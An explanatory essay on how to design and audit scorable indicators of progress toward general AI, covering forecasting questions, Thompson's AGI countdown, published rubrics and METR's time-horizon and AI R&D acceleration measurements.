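# Designing Progress Indicators for General AI That Can Be Scored

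## What a progress indicator is and what scoring one requires

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. There is no agreed test for it, but AI companies, academics and forecasters still publish estimates of how close it is, in forms that include percentages, lists of tasks, test scores and questions with deadlines. A progress indicator is any published measure or event meant to show how close AI is to general AI. Some indicators allow anyone to check later whether the people who relied on them were right, but many never allow this.

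On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) notes that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing from the technology site *The New Stack*, in which Brockman acknowledged that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a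 "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman's colleagues had given different answers days earlier, two of which the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports alongside his. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system worth the name before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who heads research, had said the company was 80% of the way there. Opinions outside OpenAI varied even more. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said "AGI has arrived", while the computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe Astra was AGI, because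 she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it against.

### Why nothing Astra did could settle the argument

The two sides agreed on a surprising amount. Everybody cited a result from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one kind of software around the model and 99.9% with another. In the higher-scoring setup, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Brockman announced that the test was now saturated, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that it could no longer separate systems. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus,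 a long-standing critic of the field's claims, thought the result was impressive but not proof of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

More test results would probably not have helped, because each definition of AGI in circulation leaves something open that no result can settle. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a benchmark for work of that kind, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out. Even if OpenAI had published a perfect GDPval score, somebody would still have to decide whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages. Nor would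 the score answer Johnson's objection that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite set of games can establish that a system can acquire any skill, so a low score counts against general AI but a high score leaves the question open. ARC Prize has been fairly consistent about this. Its project team wrote of the gap between human and machine learning, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," a line quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. When it launched the benchmark, it also warned that saturation would not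 prove AGI. Google DeepMind's framework, as Huxiu describes it, divides cognition into ten faculties and compares AI with ordinary people on each. Today's models do better than people on some and worse on others, so someone has to decide what profile would count as a pass.

Walsh's hat bet is closer than most of these claims to one that could be proved false, but it lacks a list of tasks, a judge and a deadline. If someone produces a task that Astra can't do, a defender can reply that it was never a cognitive task, and if nobody does, Walsh can keep looking. Brockman's suggestion that people will look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this model also leaves open which people and how many. By October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* returned to the subject, outside researchers were attributing the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, and the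 dispute was no closer to being settled.

Every good progress indicator replaces a vague concept with a question that can be tested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled the classic example. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing found "intelligent" too ill-defined to test, so he asked instead whether a person could tell the machine from another human in conversation. The interviewer remarked that AI had passed that point long ago, but neither of them took this to mean that AGI had arrived. Brockman called the concept of AGI "blurry" and said that the moment everyone would agree on, which OpenAI had once expected, never came. Turing's approach is the right one, but once a precise question has been answered, people may decide that it was never the question they cared about.

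### Four kinds of indicator

Most published indicators belong to one of four kinds. A capability meter is a single number, often a percentage, that its author adjusts by judgement as AI advances, such as Chen's 80%. A milestone list is a set of tasks or events, each ticked off when AI is judged to have achieved it. One example is the ten tasks on which Marcus bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, used to compare AI systems. Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. A forecasting question is a question about a future fact, with a date and written rules for settling the answer. An example is "Will GPT-6 score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?"

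These indicators differ in how much someone has to decide after the results are in. Chen could have said 70% or 90% on the same evidence, and no later event would show which number was correct, because nobody has said what the missing 20% consists of. Someone who writes a milestone list commits to the tasks in advance but may keep the right to judge whether a given performance counts. Benchmark answers are marked mechanically, but someone still has to interpret the results afterwards, as happened with Astra. Someone who writes a forecasting question tries to decide everything beforehand.

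These kinds of indicator can also be combined. A forecasting question can be about a benchmark score, an item on a milestone list, or even a meter ("Will Chen publicly say 90% before July 2027?"). The question about Chen would be easy to settle, but it would mostly measure Chen's behavior rather than progress toward general AI.

### A forecasting question from start to finish

The real events of 2026 would have broken the ARC-AGI-3 example. The benchmark's technical paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is dated late March and reports that humans can solve all of the games. A forecasting site could have posted the GPT-6 question that week.

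The headline is followed by the resolution criteria, the written rules for which observation makes the answer yes, no or a given number. Here, the answer might be yes if ARC Prize's first published result for a model named GPT-6 on its non-public games is 90% or higher, and no if the result is lower or if no such result appears in time. Forecasting stops on the closing date, 31 December 2026.

Until then, each participant enters a probability and can change it as news arrives. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. Someone with those scores might have put 10% on yes. In August, according to Franzen, Nvidia reported scoring 100% on the public games with an elaborate system it had built around a model. A careful forecaster might then have gone up to 25%, but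 hardly further, because the games and the conditions were different.

Sites usually summarise these entries with a community median, the middle probability when the forecasts are sorted. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20% and the average is 31%, because one extreme forecast moves the median much less than the average. Some studies report separate figures for superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Their track record is mostly on questions about politics and economics, so they may not know much about AI.

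The next step is resolution, when whoever runs the question compares the criteria with the facts and declares the answer. On 3 September ARC Prize published its first results for GPT-6, which were 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a new Provider Adapter harness. (A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its memory, tools and permitted actions.) The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The criteria had not specified which harness to use or how much effort the model should spend, and scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% across all the settings ARC Prize tried. Press reports added two more figures. Franzen cited 98.6% from OpenAI, and Forlini gave 66% for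 the standard setup, where ARC Prize has 62.7%.

Two conscientious people could disagree about whether the answer is yes or no. The site can pick one and aggrieve the forecasters who read the rules the other way, or it can declare an ambiguous resolution, which means closing a question without an answer because its rules or its source failed, so that no forecast on it is scored. An ambiguous resolution is fairer here, but it discards five months of forecasts. Such resolutions probably don't occur at random, either. Rules tend to fail when something happens that their writer did not foresee, in this case a new way of running the test, and that is when we would most like to know which forecasters did foresee it. A few more words in March, tying the question to the interface that ARC Prize applies to all companies alike, would have made the answer a clear no.

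If the outcome is clearly no, the last step is to calculate a score. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number measuring accuracy. Here, a forecast of 10% scores better than one of 60%. A single question shows little about skill, because events given a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so a forecast of 25% isn't a mistake just because the event happens. Skill becomes visible over many questions, when events given 25% happen about a quarter of the time and the forecaster has generally given higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not.

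Scoring therefore requires a probability stated in advance and an outcome that people can agree on afterwards. A benchmark score or a clearly worded milestone can serve as the outcome, but publishing either one is not a forecast. Chen's 80% is a share of a distance, not a probability, and there is no outcome to compare it with.

### Three tests for any indicator

An indicator can be scorable without being useful. The same three questions distinguish useful indicators from the rest in all four kinds.

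For a progress indicator to be scorable, two strangers must settle its outcome the same way using only the written rules and the public record. They may not ask the author, because authors fill gaps in the rules from memory of what they meant. The person who wrote the GPT-6 question in March might feel quite sure which harness was intended, but a stranger has no way to know.

A progress indicator is informative about risk if its outcome would change a reasonable estimate of that risk. One way to check is to estimate the chance of serious harm or loss of control twice, first supposing that the indicator's question resolves yes and then supposing that it resolves no. If both estimates are 10%, the indicator carries no information about risk, however precisely it is worded. The further apart the estimates are, the more informative it is. ARC-AGI-3 is moderately informative by this test. ARC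 Prize itself describes the games as deterministic, with closed-ended goals and a narrow format, so a high score is evidence about learning in unfamiliar settings and only indirect evidence about danger. The two estimates should differ much more for an indicator that tracks a risk-relevant capability, meaning an ability that would itself make serious harm or loss of control more likely, such as automating AI research.

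One test of an indicator is whether its author could change the standard after seeing results; for a good indicator, the answer is no. Goalpost shifting means changing what counts as success after seeing results, in either direction. A company that relaxes its definition when a product is ready is shifting the goalposts, as is a critic who adds a requirement whenever a machine meets the last one. The test concerns whether the author is able to change the standard, regardless of motive. It also applies to anyone whose verdict the author relies on. If a question resolves on a company's announcement, the company could change the result by changing its criteria.

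An indicator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Take the question "Will OpenAI declare that a model has reached its 'critical' threshold for cybersecurity before the end of 2026?" Strangers would have no trouble answering it, since the company made exactly that declaration about Astra. The answer also bears on risk because, as Fried explains, a model that reaches the threshold can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But the threshold is part of what Forlini calls an internal policy. OpenAI wrote it, decides when a model has met it, and can rewrite it before the next model is ready.

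## Auditing percentage meters and milestone lists

Some people who publish a percentage also publish their reasons for it, though Mark Chen did not for his 80%. Published reasons let an outsider audit the number before relying on it. The same five-step audit works for a milestone list, since a capability meter is often a milestone list with a total at the top.

1. Find the definition. Copy out every sentence in which the author explains what 100%, or a completed list, would mean. If there is more than one, look for a system that would satisfy one of them and fail another.
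2. Find the weights. Work out how much each item adds to the total, then try to reproduce the published number.
3. Find the evidence rule, meaning whatever decides that an event counts. Authors seldom write it down, so take a few events that moved the indicator and a few similar ones that did not, and look for a rule that would sort them correctly.
4. Find the judge. Note who decides, whether anyone can overrule that person, and what the person gains from a high or a low reading.
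5. Find the record of changes. Compare an old copy with the current one and check that the author has declared every difference.

### Thompson's countdown

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026) is a meter with a long public history. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant who used to chair Mensa International's committee for gifted families, sets the percentage and keeps a dated log of the events he bases it on.

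Thompson counts early work on neural networks and computing as the first 10% and puts the countdown at 20% with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Thompson raised it to 30% for GPT-3 in November 2020, 48% for GPT-4 in March 2023, 81% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and 88% for its successor o3 that December. The countdown stood at 94% in July 2025, reached 98% in July 2026 and has been at 99% since September 2026. Measured from December to December, it rose 25 points in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 8 in 2025, and it has risen 3 in 2026. AI progress has not slowed nearly that much, so a point must represent far more progress now than in 2023. The countdown did not move when Thompson logged GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman had called a "generational leap".

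The first problem is that Thompson gives two very different definitions of AGI. One is a machine that "performs at the level of an average (median) human". The other, which he calls slightly stricter, is a machine that understands the world as well as or better than "any human, in practically every field", and can also act through a body. He defines superintelligence as performing like an expert in practically any field, so a machine would meet that definition before it met the stricter one for AGI. Perhaps "any human" means any ordinary human, which would remove the contradiction, but a stranger settling a bet could not rely on that reading.

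Thompson's countdown has no published weights. Thompson describes the median human as a 30-year-old woman in India and turns the description into a table of fifteen abilities, including speaking two languages, holding about seven items in memory, telling the truth, tasting, smelling, making coffee in a strange kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. With equal weights, each ability would be worth 6.7 points. In July 2026, assembling furniture and telling the truth were not yet achieved, so equal weights would have capped the countdown at 87%, but Thompson had it at 98%. Other weights could produce 98%, but only if those two abilities together were worth no more than two points.

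Thompson once tied three requirements to particular levels. He expected truthfulness at around 50%, a robot body run by a language model at around 60%, and the coffee test at around 80%. In that test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine walks into a strange house and makes a cup of coffee. The countdown reached 50% in June 2023, when Harvard researchers published a method for making a model's answers more truthful, but Thompson did not mark truthfulness as met until October 2026, when the countdown was at 99%. The countdown passed 80% when o1 solved a set of hard written prompts, although Thompson's table marks the coffee test as unmet in every column before 2026. Whether the 60% requirement was met on schedule is more arguable. The countdown passed that level in December 2023 because of a high score on a knowledge test, but Thompson had been logging robots connected to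 language models since the start of that year.

The rule for what evidence moves the countdown is hard to reconstruct. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the countdown went up a point. A year later models from OpenAI and Google reached gold, and it stayed at 94%. A median human could not win either medal, so by the shorter definition neither result should have counted. Thompson logged six advances at 97% between January and June 2026, and has logged several more at 99%. Repeating a number is fine if it means the advance was relevant but too small to count. But the countdown rose to 97% on an announcement that Google and Boston Dynamics planned to put Google's models into Atlas robots, and it did not move for a robot that cracked eggs with one hand and solved a Rubik's cube.

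The table and the log also disagree. Furniture assembly is ticked for 2026, but in July Thompson wrote that the IKEA test "remains open", because Google's newest robot screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time. The tick may be an old projection for the year or may record something later, and the column heading doesn't show which. Touch is also ticked, although Thompson describes two of the three abilities in that row, sensing temperature and texture, as still open.

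Thompson has both tightened and loosened the requirement for the last percentage point. In February 2025, according to a copy of the countdown from that spring, he wrote that it would hit 100% as soon as the combination of multimodal models and humanoid bodies "comes to life". By July 2026 he was reporting a model that controlled entire humanoids, and the countdown went to 98%. In September he wanted "average-human reliability" for the final 1%, and in October "a single demonstration". A robot that succeeds once in fifty attempts would meet the October standard but fall far short of the September one.

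Thompson alone sets the countdown's percentage. Mark Gubrud, who used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, declared that AGI had arrived. Thompson logged the declaration in March 2026 but left the countdown at 97%. The countdown also advertises a newsletter he sells, though it is hard to say whether that would push his estimate up or down.

Thompson recorded some changes but not others. He made two undeclared edits between the early 2025 copy and the one from November 2026. He removed a November 2023 note dismissing rumours about an OpenAI project called Q*, and added an entry under December 2024. Removing the Q* note did little damage because it carried no percentage. He handled the GPT-4o entry better, marking it as amended and linking to an explanation.

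Some readers used the log to predict when the countdown would reach 100%. In June 2023 Dennis Xiloj gave the milestones to GPT-4, which predicted 18 July 2025. Another reader fitted a curve the next month and got October 2026. Two later attempts gave January 2025 and July 2026. The countdown stood at 94%, 99%, 88% and 98% on those dates, respectively, so all four predictions were wrong. Unlike the countdown, these predictions could be proved wrong, although Thompson could have made any of them come true by awarding the remaining points.

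The log is much better than the percentage. Thompson dates each entry by month and usually links to the paper, announcement or video. He includes unflattering figures, such as the one for the light bulb, and often explains why a result did not count. In April 2026, for example, he called a ByteDance continual-learning method a stepping stone and did not change the percentage. Anybody who wants to write forecasting questions about household robots could start with the log. Unlike most people who publish a percentage, Thompson also explains enough of his reasoning for an outsider to find the faults in it.

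### What a published rubric repairs

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace this kind of judgement with a marking scheme. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through statistical analysis of which test scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points.

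| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains divide into smaller tests with their own weights. Retrieval, for instance, gives 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucinations, and both models scored 4 on fluency and 0 on avoiding hallucinations.

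This repairs the definition and the weights. Anyone can reproduce the 57 by adding a column, and anyone who thinks it is too low has to say which cell is wrong. It also protects against one kind of goalpost shifting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-domain structure comes from earlier psychological theory, so nobody can drop an awkward domain after seeing a model's results without declaring a revision.

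Thompson's countdown had GPT-4 at 48% and o3, which he treats as comparable to GPT-5, at 88%. His definition requires a body, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills. (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that the underlying theory includes and they left out.) Since these models had no bodies, one would expect the more demanding definition to give the lower score, but it gave a much higher one.

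Thompson replied in October 2025. He called the theory controversial, complained that one of the paper's authors was a long-time critic of AI from New York University (evidently Gary Marcus), and argued that an intelligence that can't act physically isn't general. This last objection is a disagreement about what AGI means, which an audit can't settle. He also accused the paper of moving the goalposts from an average human to an expert. He has a point, because Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. But his own stricter definition says "any human", which weakens the accusation.

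### What a rubric leaves to judgement

Published weights can still be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe theirs as one of many possible configurations. Their equal split oddly gives planning a trip under constraints the same 1 point as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. GPT-5's total is sensitive to the weights. It would be 63% without long-term memory storage, and 44% if storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

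Adding up the domain scores also lets a strength in one domain offset the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing new memories. It earns nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information across sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

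Hendrycks and colleagues would not use a sum if they took the engine comparison literally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) identifies their total as an arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero for any system that scores zero in any domain. That seems right for a test of generality, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide thirty points of progress. No single number can show both the progress and the zeros, so it is better to publish all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

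The scheme still specifies the evidence rule and the judge only loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks with examples rather than setting a fixed test, and graders may use the best tests available at the time. This makes the scheme harder to game by training on the questions, but it also means that two careful graders can disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Graders could disagree about the zero for memory storage, for example, because ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025. One grader might count that as storing memories, and another might call it a search tool attached to a model that stores no memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in the definition, which does not state whether performance that depends on prompting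 is enough.

A rubric also produces no scores until someone applies it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, which is almost a forecast. Ten months later, the project's official site still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even GPT-5's score has shifted slightly. Thompson and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* both quote 58%, while the current paper gives 57%.

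### Levels and profiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind have avoided percentages of AGI altogether. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by how well it performs and by how wide a range of tasks it covers. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six levels:

- Level 0 is no AI.
- Level 1, Emerging, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
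- Level 2, Competent, is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert, is at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso, is at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman, is better than all humans.

For a general system to earn a level, it must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks are not required.

Six coarse levels at least don't imply the precision of a 1% step. But Morris and colleagues never define "most" numerically, and they describe their ratings of systems as approximate until somebody builds a standard set of tests. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging in September 2023. They have since renamed the Virtuoso level Exceptional and recorded the change in a footnote, which is good practice.

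*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such tests might work. Some of the ten faculties in its framework, such as attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, have no separate domain in the ten-domain score. Evaluators would give a system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would audit both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the share of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. Of the schemes here, this is the best answer to the questions about evidence and judges.

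So far the framework is mostly a plan. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues plot belong to three hypothetical systems, because many of the tests do not exist yet. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google also launched a public competition to build some of the missing tests. The competition covered half of the framework's faculties, which an entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), lists as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

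Burnell and colleagues also leave open how to combine several tests into one score for a faculty. They prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that the harness then affects how intelligent a model appears. For example, a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. As with ARC-AGI-3, a low score would be more conclusive than a high one. They write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty lacks human generality, but that even one at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

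The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tests. Thompson compares machines with the median human, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues with adults who already have the relevant skill, and Burnell and colleagues with adults who finished secondary school. A model could score above the midpoint of one group and below that of another, so two indicators can differ on whether it has reached "human level" even when its measured performance is the same.

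### Turning the last 1% into a claim

According to Thompson, what remained in September 2026 was embodiment, adaptive learning and sensory grounding. Furniture assembly is the easiest part to pin down. A claim about it has to choose between reliability and a single demonstration, and it has to take the decision away from both Thompson and the robot's maker. Here is one version:

> By 31 December 2027, an organisation will publish a test of a robot it neither built nor paid for. In the test, the robot will fully assemble a flat-packed IKEA chest of drawers without human control in at least eight of ten consecutive attempts. The testers will choose the chest model and the room on the day, and each attempt will last no more than four hours.

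If nobody has published such a result by that date, the claim is wrong, whatever the countdown shows. A promotional video or a single lucky success would not satisfy it. The thresholds of four hours and eight out of ten are somewhat arbitrary, but they are public in advance, so Thompson could not adjust them in October to suit a robot released in September. A full forecasting question would need a few more rules, for instance on damaged parts. Success would not establish AGI, since a robot could build the chest and have no sense of taste. But someone who thinks general AI is 99% complete can assign this claim a probability now, and anyone can score it in January 2028.

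## Choosing indicators that track dangerous capabilities

The chest-of-drawers claim would be easy to settle, but a robot assembling furniture shouldn't make anyone much more worried about AI. To find indicators that do bear on risk, it helps to start with a harm, ask what an AI system would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, and then look for observable evidence of that ability. Information gets lost at both steps, because a system may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, or it may have the ability while other obstacles still prevent the harm.

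Three paths to harm get most of the attention: automated AI research, cyberattack and help with biological weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, assesses each separately. The best available measure comes much closer to the harm for some of these paths than for others.

### Automated AI research

If AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, their abilities might improve faster than people could test or understand them. AI already does part of this work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, some observers think full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The share of code that AI writes can't settle this, because both groups expect it to rise. A more useful indicator would be how large a piece of work an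 AI system can finish alone.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take many hours.
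2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. Where nobody has finished a task, it estimates the time.
3. It has an AI agent attempt each task several times and records how often the agent succeeds.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rates against the logarithm of the human times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

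The curve is easiest to write using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4. With both horizons in minutes, 4 = (719/70)^*k*, so *k* is about 0.6. The same curve gives the model an 81% chance on a one-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails many tasks that take a person an afternoon and completes some that take a week.

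The choice of success rate also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than 80% longer than GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon is only 27% longer.

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of human work (about 167 hours) in spring 2028. METR later estimated a doubling time of just over four months for models since 2023, which would bring the date forward to mid-2027. Either date would do as a baseline, a simple extrapolation that a forecaster should beat.

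The measure is least reliable for long tasks. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and later revised the figure to just under 12 hours. The interval was wide because the test contained few tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and without failures the data don't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Stronger models have come out since, and a post featured on METR's home page describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

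Even a precise time horizon would not fully measure how much AI agents speed up a laboratory's research. The tasks used to measure it have clear goals and marking schemes, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. A newer test called TasteVal tries to measure that skill. A laboratory may also have to wait for computing power, however quickly its agents write code. So there is a case for measuring how fast the laboratory's models improve.

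### Measuring the speed-up itself

METR tried to do this at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the set-up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

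The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

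Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Such qualifications are easily lost in summaries, as when AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

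METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress had doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

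Easier measures gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that quicker preparation doesn't shorten the wait for a training run, and that trying more ideas doesn't guarantee a useful one. In a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used code output to estimate a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66 times under one set of assumptions, but explained why this might also be too high. AI code could be more than twice as long as human code for the same job, and some of it might be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as the usual kind.

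Even Anthropic's more careful indicators can give conflicting results for the same model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, compares two results for an unreleased system called Model 2. On the capability index, it was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The blogger guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for a particular purpose and left out some general skills. If so, the broad index would miss the ability that matters most for this path to harm.

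No outsider can properly check METR's conclusion. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up its competitors. That may well be true, but because of the redactions, two strangers with only the public record could not reproduce the estimate, though they could still settle a question about which number METR would publish.

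Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's October report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. According to the technology site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

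The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. If the term is understood this broadly, Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the report, since AI could be doing a lot of useful work without speeding up overall progress much. The situation may also have changed between October and late November.

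The Google and Anthropic findings are also compatible, because they concern different companies, with different indexes and starting dates, and Google assessed itself. METR's figure is the better evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic because outsiders chose the method, but it provides little evidence about Google. A fair comparison would need one evaluator to measure both companies over the same period and in the same unit.

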